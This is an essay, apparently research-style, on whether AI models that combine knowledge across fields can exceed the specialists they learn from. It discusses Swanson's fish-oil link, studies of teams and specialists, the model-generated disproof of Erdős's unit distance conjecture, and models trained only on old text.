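This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.05 for the difference between five of 11 and one of nine, but Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for such small groups, gives about 0.16. If the two oils worked equally well, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. PeaceHealth's *Raynaud's Disease (Holistic)*, a guide for patients, gives fish oil two stars out of three, the grade for contradictory, insufficient or preliminary evidence.

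Doctors might also have reached the idea without Swanson. The researchers who ran the trial wanted to try fish oil because omega-3 fatty acids help blood vessels cope with a poor blood supply, so they may not have drawn on his work. Belch, Shaw and colleagues had already tested a different oil on 21 patients in *Evening primrose oil (Efamol) in the treatment of Raynaud's phenomenon* (1985), hoping that one of its fatty acids would help the body make more of a substance that doctors otherwise had to inject into a vein.

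Swanson did make other finds this way, though. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists them, including links between magnesium and migraine and between the amino acid arginine and the growth factor somatomedin C. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* points out that one literature may also hold an unnoticed refutation of a hypothesis in another.

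### Finding the right pair

Once someone has suggested fish oil for Raynaud's, a doctor and a nutritionist can check the reasoning in an afternoon. Thinking of it is much harder, because Raynaud's is connected to so many other things. Using only medical records from before 1986, *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* found 1,852 terms that could link Raynaud's to something else, of which only 148 were useful. Fish oil ranked 141st among the candidates. Training a program to discard unhelpful links, along with other filtering, raised it to 80th.

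*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* reports an even lower rank for fish oil, which came 1,025th among candidates ordered by the number of links they shared with Raynaud's. Magnesium came 166th for migraine. The paper also says that Swanson did not find these pairs by open-ended search, which is hard to reconcile with *EpiphaNet*'s account of him working outward from Raynaud's. If he already had fish oil in mind, he solved a much easier problem than a model would face starting from the disease alone.

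The pooled-team standard overstates what teams can do here, because it assumes that somebody has already gathered the relevant specialists. A thousand fields contain 499,500 possible pairs, too many for anyone to organise a meeting for each. A model could try the pairs one at a time, as some researchers propose, but it would then need a good way to pick out a promising candidate, such as fish oil, from a thousand others.

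### The burden of knowledge

People who can connect several fields on their own may be getting rarer. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) points out that people must learn what is already known before they can build on it, and that this takes longer as knowledge grows. They can respond by studying for longer, or by learning a narrower field and relying on colleagues for the rest.

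Jones found signs of both in US patents. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among people who made their first invention between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that invention rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialization, he checked how often people who had invented alone switched to a different technical category on their next patent. The chance of switching fell by about 6% per decade.

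Oddly, inventors don't start later in fields that have more to learn. They made their first invention at an average age of about 29 in 31 of the 36 fields that Jones compared. Team sizes varied much more, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs. In his mathematical model, the cost of an education is

$$E=(bD)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here *D* is the depth of knowledge in an area, *b* is the breadth of it that a person chooses to learn, and ε is a positive constant. In the model, people move toward the areas that pay best until they choose the same *E* in every area. Doubling *D* then halves *b*. Inventors in the deeper area start work at the same age as those in the shallower one, but each covers half as much of the area and needs more colleagues.

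Not everyone accepts this explanation. In *Big Ideas or Specialization*, Franz considers whether teams are growing because inventors have bigger ideas, which need knowledge from distant fields. That could explain the larger teams, but it doesn't obviously explain why people who work alone now switch fields less often. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* objects that new discoveries often replace old knowledge, so nobody has to master alchemy before learning chemistry. This objection is fair, but it probably applies better to some fields than to others, and a chemist still has to learn most of the chemistry that came after alchemy.

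### Comic books, journals and Soviet mathematics

*Superman or the Fantastic Four?* (Taylor and Greve, 2006) compared individual creators with teams in the comic-book industry. It found that individuals combined diverse knowledge more effectively than teams did, though the value of the teams' comics varied more.

Big Think's *Lateral thinking* reports that three people who had each worked in one genre, such as crime or fantasy, did better than one person who had worked in two. But someone who had worked in more than four genres did better than a team whose members had the same genres between them. The exact threshold may be unreliable, since it comes from a popular retelling. It is also unclear whether breadth caused the better results, because publishers may keep offering new genres to creators who are unusually good to begin with.

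A far larger study seems to favour teams. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million scientific papers to see which journals each paper cited together. For every pair of journals, they compared the actual number of joint citations with the number that would occur if citations were shuffled at random:

$$z=\frac{\text{actual number}-\text{average number after shuffling}}{\text{standard deviation after shuffling}}$$

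A negative *z* means the pairing is rarer than chance would produce. Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as novel if roughly a tenth or more of its pairings had negative scores. They counted it as conventional if its median score was in the upper half of all papers. The table shows the share of each kind that became "hits", meaning the 5% of papers with the most citations.

| Median pairing | Novel | Not novel |
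|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers mostly combined familiar sources but added a few unusual ones. Uzzi and colleagues call this pattern nearly universal, which is a bit strong. A later chapter, *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, reports that such papers had the highest hit rate in 64.4% of 243 subfields.

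Teams produced novel papers more often than single authors did. Of papers with one author, 36.1% were novel, compared with 39.8% for two authors and 49.7% for three or more. Larger teams also tended to get more citations for nearly any mix of novel and conventional sources.

The comic-book and journal results conflict less than they seem to, because the number of authors is a poor measure of breadth. Most people who write alone may be specialists, while a team of three could include somebody who knows several fields. Taylor and Greve's result is about individuals and teams with the same range of experience. Quite possibly, teams usually have more breadth, but a single person who has it makes better use of it. Uzzi and colleagues didn't measure what each author knew, so their data can't confirm this.

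The value of breadth may also depend on how quickly a field is changing. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had been well ahead in some subfields, but their government had kept much of their work from the outside world. When that work became available, those subfields suddenly moved faster for everyone else. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

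Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields before the Soviet collapse, and generalists were among the 10% with the most varied publications. The researchers compared how each group's output changed after 1989 in subfields where Soviet work mattered most and in the rest. They counted each paper as one plus its later citations.

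In the slower subfields, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to that of generalists. In the faster ones, it rose by about 43% relative to that of generalists, because specialists there did about 83% better than the 22% fall would predict (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). The pattern also held among mathematicians in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs is unlikely to explain it.

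Teodoridis and colleagues think generalists do well in a slow field because specialists there run out of new ways to combine familiar ideas. When a field speeds up, specialists can absorb new results faster than people who divide their attention. The generalists they studied weren't very broad, though. Someone who split her papers evenly between two subfields of pure mathematics would just have qualified, and her knowledge is much narrower than that of someone who knows both mathematics and medicine. They also compared individuals with each other, so their results don't show whether one broad person does better than a team.

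There may be no general answer to whether one person or a team does better. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals?* describes an experiment in which 1,231 people did 20 different tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Whether working in a group helped depended heavily on the task. Writing a comic, citing an unusual journal and proving a theorem are different enough that each study could be right about its own subject.

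### What carries over to a model

None of these studies tested AI models, so applying them to models takes some guesswork. The burden of knowledge is the easiest human disadvantage to set aside. Jones contrasts what a person knows with a physical asset, which one owner can hand to another. A trained model is more like the asset, because developers pay to train it once and can then run as many copies as they have computers for, while every new chemist has to start from the beginning.

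A model also reduces the need for conversation between specialists. Ten specialists who must all talk to each other form 45 pairs, and each pair may use different words for the same thing or disagree about what counts as evidence. Teodoridis and colleagues describe how long it takes a human generalist to learn the habits of several research communities. A language model has already learned to predict how all of them write, so it should be fairly good at recognising that two papers describe the same property of blood in different terms, which is the kind of connection Swanson needed.

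But a person who knows several fields has usually worked in them, and has had to connect them to get anything done. A model can learn each field from separate documents without ever practising connecting them. Abreu and colleagues' model usually failed to join facts from different experts. In that respect it resembled a team whose members rarely speak more than it resembled one of Taylor and Greve's experienced creators. Writing out the intermediate step helped considerably. Swanson used a similar method, reasoning explicitly from the disease to the blood and then to the oil.

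Specialists' advantage in fast-moving fields may also hold against a model, though for a different reason. A model doesn't run out of time to read journals, but its training text ends on a certain date, and the newest results make up very little of that text. A model that can search the web may find those results, but it hasn't had a specialist's practice in using them.

Specialists on a team also catch each other's mistakes, which may be the hardest advantage for one model to reproduce. Teodoridis and colleagues recount a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people a series of water-jug problems that could all be solved with one method. None of the people who practised this method on the full series noticed a much simpler solution to later problems, but over 60% did in a group that Luchins had warned to be careful. A colleague from another field can give that kind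 of warning because she hasn't picked up the same habit. Ten copies of one model probably all have it, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people with different training. That may be why o3 gained little accuracy from playing all five doctors on Nori and colleagues' panel.

Breadth and depth can come from different sources. Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age* that specialists produced 11% more creative solutions when algorithms showed them diverse information. With standard search tools, they did no better than novices. A broad model might therefore be most useful for suggesting that a doctor look at fish oil, while the doctor works out whether the idea makes sense and how to test it.

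## Has broad knowledge led models to discoveries that specialists missed?

Broad knowledge probably helped a model make at least one discovery that specialists had missed, in mathematics in 2026. Before that, the lack of such discoveries was a puzzle. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking a scientist on his show why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and see a cure.

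### Why models had found so little

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for Marginal Revolution, joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He has since become less sure. The joke is partly right, because a chatbot responds only when prompted, and few people think to ask about a link between, for example, fish and a circulation disorder. But the essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, points out that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously since late 2022. Some of them should have found such a connection by accident.

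In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blames the lack of breakthroughs from language models on how developers train and test them. He says he was a straight-A student who became a mediocre researcher because he could answer any question in the book but couldn't think of one that wasn't there. Wolf thinks language models have the same limitation. He says they do "manifold filling", meaning they fill the gaps between things people already know. In his view, a real breakthrough is more like Copernicus deciding that all the textbooks were wrong about the sun.

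This explains why no model has made a discovery like Copernicus's, but Patel asked for much less. Swanson's suggestion of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome filled a gap between two sets of published papers without contradicting either. If models are good at filling such gaps, they should have produced many suggestions like it.

Gwern thinks that models lack the background thinking people do without trying. A person's mind wanders when she isn't working on anything, and it occasionally connects two things she hadn't thought about for years. Because a model's training has stopped, it also wouldn't learn from such thoughts if it had them. Gwern proposes a "day-dreaming loop" to make up for this. A program picks two stored ideas at random, and one model looks for a non-obvious link between them. A second model scores the link for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best links go back into the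 store, where the program can combine them with other ideas.

Goedecke, in *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, responds to sceptics who hold that a program trained to predict text can't produce a new idea. He argues that people also get their ideas by recombining what they have read and experienced. He also considers whether models need to run experiments before they can discover anything. He thinks mathematics is the best argument against this, because mathematicians don't need laboratories and models hadn't produced interesting mathematics either. He wrote this when o3 was a leading model. The mathematical results of 2026 have removed that counterexample, so the lack of experiments is now a better explanation for the shortage of discoveries in other sciences.

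Patel's comparison may also overestimate people. Nobody has ever memorized that much, so we don't know what such a person would notice, and people who know a lot do miss what their knowledge implies. Wolf's own example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using to edit genes. He says this took 25 years, but that overstates the delay, because biologists found the repeated stretches of DNA in the 1980s and only showed in 2007 that they were part of an immune system. Even so, the whole field took about five years to turn a system that cuts chosen DNA into a gene-editing tool.

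### Half a million pairs of fields

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, thinks that people leave most connections between fields unexplored. He has spent his career learning one field after another and applying the tools of each to the problems of the others, which he says has made him more productive with age. Universities discourage working across fields. Organizers of a conference on two fields usually invite the most prestigious people from each, and seldom the less prestigious ones who work on both. Hanson concludes that different fields have held contradictory beliefs for a long time without anyone noticing.

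In 2026 Hanson proposed that a language model take two distant fields, look for places where its knowledge of one conflicts with its knowledge of the other, and work out a consistent view. The model would then use the improved views to compare more fields. Hanson admits that models may not yet reason well enough for this.

With *N* fields, each can pair with *N* − 1 others. Multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

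$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

For 1,000 fields this gives the 499,500 pairs mentioned earlier. Computers could search that many, but a pair of fields is a very vague search target. Gwern's loop compares individual ideas. If each field contained 1,000 ideas, each pair of fields would give a million pairs of ideas, and the whole search would cover about half a trillion. At one second per pair, a single copy of a model would need almost 16,000 years. Many copies could share the work, but running them would cost money.

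Nearly all of these pairs would yield nothing. Gwern guesses that daydreaming could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and he doubts that anyone can save much by skipping unlikely pairs, because the most valuable connections may look the least likely. But he thinks the search can ignore combinations of three or more ideas, because once a good pair is back in the store as a single idea, the program can combine it with a third.

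One of Hanson's readers raised a more basic problem in the comments on Overcoming Bias: people who borrow an idea from another field usually borrow the public version, without the conditions under which experts trust it. A language model has an advantage over most of these people because it was trained on the experts' own papers as well as the popular accounts. But experts don't write down all of those conditions, and the popular accounts often outnumber the papers.

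### Why checking costs more than generating

Gwern expects the second model's job to be easier than the first's, just as it is easier to laugh at a pun than to make one up. That is plausible if the second model only has to judge whether an idea is interesting, but finding out whether the idea is true is usually much harder.

Suppose one pair of fields in 10,000 yields a good idea, or about 50 of the 499,500 pairs. A critic that approved 90% of the good ideas and only 1% of the bad ones would approve 45 good ideas and almost 5,000 bad ones. An expert who spent a day on each would need about 20 years to check them, and more than 99% of her days would be spent on bad ideas. She would also need to know both fields, or find a colleague who knew the other. Gwern notes that a search like this can also backfire by finding bad ideas that the critic wrongly approves.

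First Proof, a test of ten research-level problems created by 11 research mathematicians, shows the scale of this difficulty in practice. The Sociable reports that when the First Proof team tried GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and other systems, they confidently offered proofs of all ten problems, but only two proofs survived expert review. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that after further attempts, all the models together had solved perhaps eight of the problems, along with producing "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models would cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a long calculation. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without experts.

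Generating proofs is cheap by comparison. OpenAI later used an early version of its Astra model to obtain ten new results in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the company estimated finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for another of its models. That is about $200 per result, which would pay for only a few hours of a mathematician's time.

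Computers can do some of the checking in mathematics. If someone translates a proof into Lean, a formal language, a program can verify every step. Most of science has no similar method, and checking a suggestion like Swanson's takes a trial on patients.

### The unit distance problem

The best evidence that a model can find what specialists missed is a result OpenAI (2026) announced in May. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

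Erdős found that a finer grid does better. Two points on an ordinary grid are √65 apart if they differ by 1 in one direction and 8 in the other, or by 4 and 7, because 1² + 8² and 4² + 7² both equal 65. Counting every direction, a point well inside a large grid has 16 neighbours at that distance. If the grid then shrinks until √65 becomes one unit, it contains about 8*n* pairs. Some larger numbers are the sum of two squares in more ways, so larger grids can do better still, and the number of pairs reaches

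$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

Here *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* also grows, though extremely slowly, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for almost 80 years nobody found one. OpenAI's model proved him wrong, with arrangements for infinitely many values of *n* that have at least

$$n^{1+\delta}$$

pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The model didn't work out a value for δ. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified proof in which it is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and a refinement by one of them, Will Sawin, raises it to 0.014. Even the tiny value is enough to disprove the conjecture, because a fixed exponent eventually overtakes one that shrinks toward zero.

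The proof combines discrete geometry, the study of arrangements such as sets of points, with algebraic number theory, the study of extensions of the whole numbers. Erdős's grid belongs to one such extension, the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Erdős kept to that system and used more and more prime numbers, while the model used a fixed set of primes and a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Algebraic number theorists already knew how to show that suitable systems exist.

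The nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* were themselves divided by field. Noga Alon, who works in combinatorics, says that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. The number theorists Melanie Matchett Wood and Arul Shankar had never heard of it. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little, but says he doesn't know enough number theory to assess the proof in detail. Most of the people who wanted an answer lacked the tools to find it, and many mathematicians who had those tools were unaware of the problem.

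Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, lists four things that a mathematician would have needed to do to find the proof:

- spend a lot of time on this problem;
- try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed;
- expect other number systems to be worth exploring at length;
- know enough of the relevant number theory to see that existing results would finish the job.

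If one good mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet them all. The last two are probably correlated, so the true share may be higher, but Bloom's list helps explain why so many capable people missed the proof.

Only the fourth condition is about breadth of knowledge. Jacob Tsimerman knew the number theory, had briefly tried to build a counterexample, and had considered number systems of increasing complexity. He gave up on them because such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail. Sawin explains that the idea looked unpromising because replacing Erdős's number system with any other single system gives exactly his original bound, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Tsimerman thinks the model's advantage may be that it can work on difficult material for longer without getting overwhelmed.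 Bloom similarly credits the result to superhuman patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

Gowers tries to make this more precise. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof as roughly

$$2^k+t$$

where *k* is the length in bits of the hints that an expert would need, and *t* is the time she would then take to finish the proof. The first term is there because an expert with no hints could try every possible sequence of *k* bits. "Look for a counterexample" might be a one-bit hint. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs only a short sequence of hints, and that some earlier human breakthroughs needed longer ones. A model that knows the literature and doesn't have to ration its time should do especially well when the hints are short but experts have little reason to try them. He doesn't expect models to stay limited to such problems for long.

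Wood believes that if, a month earlier, someone had gathered the mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks* and asked them to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's. But she adds that nobody had a reason to gather them or to look. So the model seems to have outperformed the field as it was organized, though the right group of people could probably have matched it.

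People did contribute. OpenAI's researchers included the problem in a collection of Erdős problems on which they were testing the model. The model produced the proof in one go, and the researchers improved the write-up with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and made it simpler and more general. Wood complains that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related work, and warns that a success like this doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong. Still, the model came up with the mathematics itself, and the experts who checked it had no doubt that it was correct.

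It is much less clear whether imitation explains the result. OpenAI calls the system a general-purpose reasoning model and says it had no special training for mathematics, but the announcement doesn't explain how the company trained it. The model could easily have learned number theory by imitating text, but its persistence is harder to explain that way. Shankar says most of the model's written reasoning was about finding a counterexample, whereas Bloom thinks people had mostly tried to prove the conjecture. A model that copied mathematicians' usual approach to this problem would have tried to prove it too. A reader of Masley's blog observes that training after the imitation stage rewards a model for reaching the goal, whether or not it gets there as a human would. The persistence could well have come from that training, in which case the proof is evidence for breadth combined with reinforcement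 learning.

The connection between the two fields may matter more than the answer. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) appeared in the same month, cites the *Remarks*, and concerns another well-known conjecture that Erdős helped to pose. Bloom expects number theorists to look for more such opportunities in geometry.

### 722 manuscripts at once

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems or groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. That suggests OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. The model's success rate could be different, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results and included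 some wrong ones.

Some of OpenAI's manuscripts were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification.

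Only three of the 722 results had been withdrawn, but mathematicians had hardly started checking the rest, so this is not yet strong evidence that they are correct. OpenAI reports that it found the three errors in its own audit. An average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, whereas mathematicians often need months to review a major proof. OpenAI had translated many of the proofs into Lean, which makes them much easier to check, but someone still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

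The release so far provides little evidence about whether breadth led to the discoveries. The results span algebra, geometry, logic and computer science, so one model can work in many parts of mathematics, but that range could be due to selection alone. To tell whether the model connected distant fields, mathematicians would have to do for many of these papers what Alon and colleagues did for one. OpenAI also didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who wrote them suggested any of the connections.

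Litt believes AI has so far done its best independent mathematics by going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. That partly answers Cowen's joke, because people did start asking. This approach also differs from what Hanson and Gwern have in mind, because a person has already stated every problem on the list and thought it worth solving, so the model doesn't have to find the question.

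### Two disputed results in biology

The claims from biology are weaker. In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, in which several copies of a language model propose and criticize hypotheses, suggested how certain pieces of virus-like DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but hadn't yet published it. They had published an important part of the answer in 2023, though, and the system had received that paper. It still had to infer the rest, but that step was much smaller than the first reports implied and stayed within microbiology. The researchers also supplied the question and much of the background, and their own earlier experiments verified the answer.

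In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the specialists hadn't missed the discovery, and Claude helped with something they had brought to it. Both AI systems were trained by imitation and other methods, so neither case could show much about imitation alone, even without the disputes.

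Mathematics probably came first because nearly everything needed for a proof is already in the text that models learn from. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, argues that discoveries across the natural sciences will require training on data from telescopes, medical scanners and other instruments, as well as papers. She also reports some direct evidence that breadth can help. In early tests on the physics of fluids, models that first trained on simulations of oceans or biological fluids did better afterwards in areas such as aerodynamics and astrophysics. But these models learned from simulated physics instead of human writing, and the fields are closely related, so it is unclear whether a language model would benefit similarly from reading law before chemistry.

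### Models that stop at a date

Wolf suggests a cleaner test: asking a model about a discovery made after its training data ends. The easiest way to get such a model would be to tell a modern one to forget everything after a certain year. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines prompts that give a model a cutoff date and tell it to assume that it never learned anything later. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that these prompts don't work reliably, especially when the later knowledge is connected to the question only by cause and effect. A model pretending to live in 1985 might never mention the fish-oil trial but still suggest blood thickness as a promising subject to investigate.

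Researchers have therefore begun to train models only on old text. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Its developers avoided modern AI tools for turning scanned pages into text, because those tools can insert facts from the present. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM and tests it and other historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cut-off date, later text has probably leaked into its training. The models became worse at predicting descriptions of events from around their cut-off dates onward, as expected if later text had not leaked in.

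*SciTBERT* (2026) is closer to what a test of scientific discovery needs. Its 13 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, were each trained from scratch using only papers, patents and web text produced by the end of that year. They were trained only to predict the 30% of tokens hidden in each passage, so they belong under "imitation alone". However, they are suited to comparing and classifying texts, and can't write a hypothesis and argue for it.

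So far, no published experiment seems to have taken a model like these and measured how many later discoveries it could make by joining what was already in print. Luo and colleagues' small neuroscience model came close, but it only had to choose between two versions of each result. A proper test would have the model propose its own connections, and would count the failures as well as the successes. If it proposed *k* connections and *h* of them later proved correct, the useful figure would be

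$$\frac{h/k}{H/P}$$

where *H* is the number of correct connections among all *P* possible ones. A value of 1 would mean that the model did no better than picking at random. Specialists from the same period would set a much tougher standard, and their published predictions could provide it.

Such a test could not credit a model for finding a connection that people have yet to make. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because old text is scarce and the models trained on it are small. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a quarter of what Allen-Zhu used for most of his experimental models, and the companies behind today's chatbots use far more.

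*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect failure, arguing that language models face a formal limit on producing scientific data beyond their training distribution. It defines this limit using the dates of the training documents, the contexts the model has learned from, and their "typical continuations". The argument is convincing for measurements, since a model can't learn from reading what an instrument will show if nothing written so far implies it. It is less convincing for connections between published facts, because the limit there depends on how much counts as a typical continuation. The unit distance proof, for example, first appeared in May 2026 but used results that were already in print.

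## Does combining fields count as exceeding the demonstrators?

A model that combines fields can do better than each of its demonstrators without doing better than all of them together. People can therefore agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether it exceeded its demonstrators. Part of the disagreement is about what "exceeded" means, and the rest is about whether predicting human text can teach a model anything that people's pooled knowledge doesn't already contain.

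### Answers that no demonstrator could give

Cunningham thinks a model can exceed its demonstrators, and he illustrates this with a graph. Each question asks for the height of the land at some point along a line of latitude. One person has surveyed the west, another has surveyed the east, and each guesses the rest. A model fitted to both surveys matches each person in the area they surveyed and beats both in the middle, because its curve has to fit what each of them found. Cunningham says this can be "functionally equivalent to inference". A model may therefore be able to answer questions that none of its demonstrators could.

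Abreu and colleagues define composition strictly. No test question can appear in the training text, so the model can't succeed by repeating an answer somebody wrote. Their model joined facts from different experts only some of the time, but a few successes are enough to refute the claim that an imitator can never outdo the people it imitates.

The claim that an imitator cannot outperform the experts it copies is too easy to refute. A clerk could copy the name of a factory's by-product from a chemist's notes and then find it on a lawyer's list of banned substances. The clerk would beat both experts at judging whether the by-product was banned, but nobody would conclude that the clerk was more intelligent than either of them.

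### A better way to use what people know

The political scientist Henry Farrell sees language models as something like that clerk. In *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, he describes AI as a new way to organize and coordinate human intelligence, and borrows the psychologist Alison Gopnik's term "cultural technology" for it. He thinks the intelligence in the chess experiment belonged to the crowd of players, and that the model extracted it. He compares this to Francis Galton's example of fairgoers, whose average guess at an ox's weight is likely to be better than their individual guesses. The failure to surpass players rated up to 1500 fits this view, because a model that reasoned about chess for itself would probably have improved on them too.

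Farrell concludes that the chess result counts against general intelligence, but Zhang and colleagues say only that it is not evidence of new reasoning. Their theory assumes that a model is tested under the same conditions as it was trained, and they say that extending the theory to composition would require dropping that assumption. Farrell grants that majority voting has limits, and wonders whether models could extract knowledge in more complex ways.

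Even the chess model did more than count votes. After about the sixteenth move, most middle-game positions were unique in the data, so at most one demonstrator had faced each of them. The model had to infer how the other players would move from what they did in other positions.

The comparison with a pooled team of specialists supports Farrell's view better than the chess example does. If Wood is right that a suitable group of mathematicians would have found the unit distance counterexample, the model did what that group could have done together. That is valuable when the group would never have met, but it doesn't show an ability beyond the group's.

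Tacit knowledge fits this view less well. People can often recognize a persuasive paragraph without being able to write one. Cunningham imagines describing a piece of text or a picture by *p* yes-or-no features, which gives 2<sup>*p*</sup> possible versions. A model that had learned people's judgements could score every version and produce the best. With 20 features there are about a million versions, which would take a panel of people a very long time to score.

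This idea is more convincing than Cunningham's evidence for it. He cites a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, but the model was trained with human ratings as a reward, not by imitation alone. He also notes that the people who wrote the summaries may not have been trying to write what the raters wanted.

### A ceiling that was never there

Yudkowsky argues that predicting human-written text can require more than human ability. One of his examples is a hash function, which turns any text into a short scrambled string. Computing the string is easy, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible. If a web page lists hashes followed by the original texts, a perfect predictor would have to recover each text from its hash, while the page's author only had to compute the hashes.

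Ordinary writing has a milder version of the same asymmetry. A person may spend days on an essay, while the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. A good predictor of people needn't think as they do, just as, in his example, someone who can predict how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't do it by being like a handaxe.

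A critic who replied under the essay agreed that the task has no upper limit but argued that we can't infer much from this about what a model will learn. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers too, but they still can't. A model has limited capacity, so training favours whatever reduces the penalty most for the capacity it uses. Predicting a person's random slips would take enormous effort for little gain. Their systematic mistakes are worth predicting, but the simplest way to do that is often to copy the process that produces them.

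Another commenter made the point with a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which in some sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is not impressive, because random play does as well. To judge a predictor, we need to know both how hard it would be to do the task perfectly and how well the predictor does it.

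Yudkowsky replied to the critic that he had meant only to show that imitation training can produce abilities people lack. He is right about that, and the critic agreed.

The argument does not settle whether a model gets its most useful abilities by imitating human reasoning or uses abilities of its own to predict people. One test is to ask a model directly how a news story will end, then ask it to predict how a person would reason step by step about the ending. If the second method works better, much of the model's skill comes from reasoning that people demonstrated. Abreu and colleagues' results with chain of thought suggest this is true for joining facts. On BrainBench, however, models beat neuroscientists without writing any reasoning, which suggests they used abilities of their own.

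### What pooled knowledge implies

Farrell and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different kinds of answer. Let *K* be everything true that people have written down, and let Cn(*K*) be everything that follows from it by logic. A model that only combines what it has read, and makes no mistakes, can never reach a conclusion outside Cn(*K*), and neither can a team of specialists who only talk to each other.

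Cunningham's example of three hidden numbers can be extended to show where that limit falls. Suppose there is a fourth number, and it was added in every question asked so far. The recorded totals of 8, 4 and 6 then show that the second number is 2, the third is 1, and the first and fourth add up to 5. The record doesn't show how to split the 5, and better reasoning wouldn't help. The answer to one new question in which the fourth number is subtracted would settle it.

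For facts about the physical world, the limit can be restrictive. Even Swanson's idea about fish oil wasn't in Cn(*K*), because "A affects B" and "B affects C" make it worth testing whether A affects C but don't prove it.

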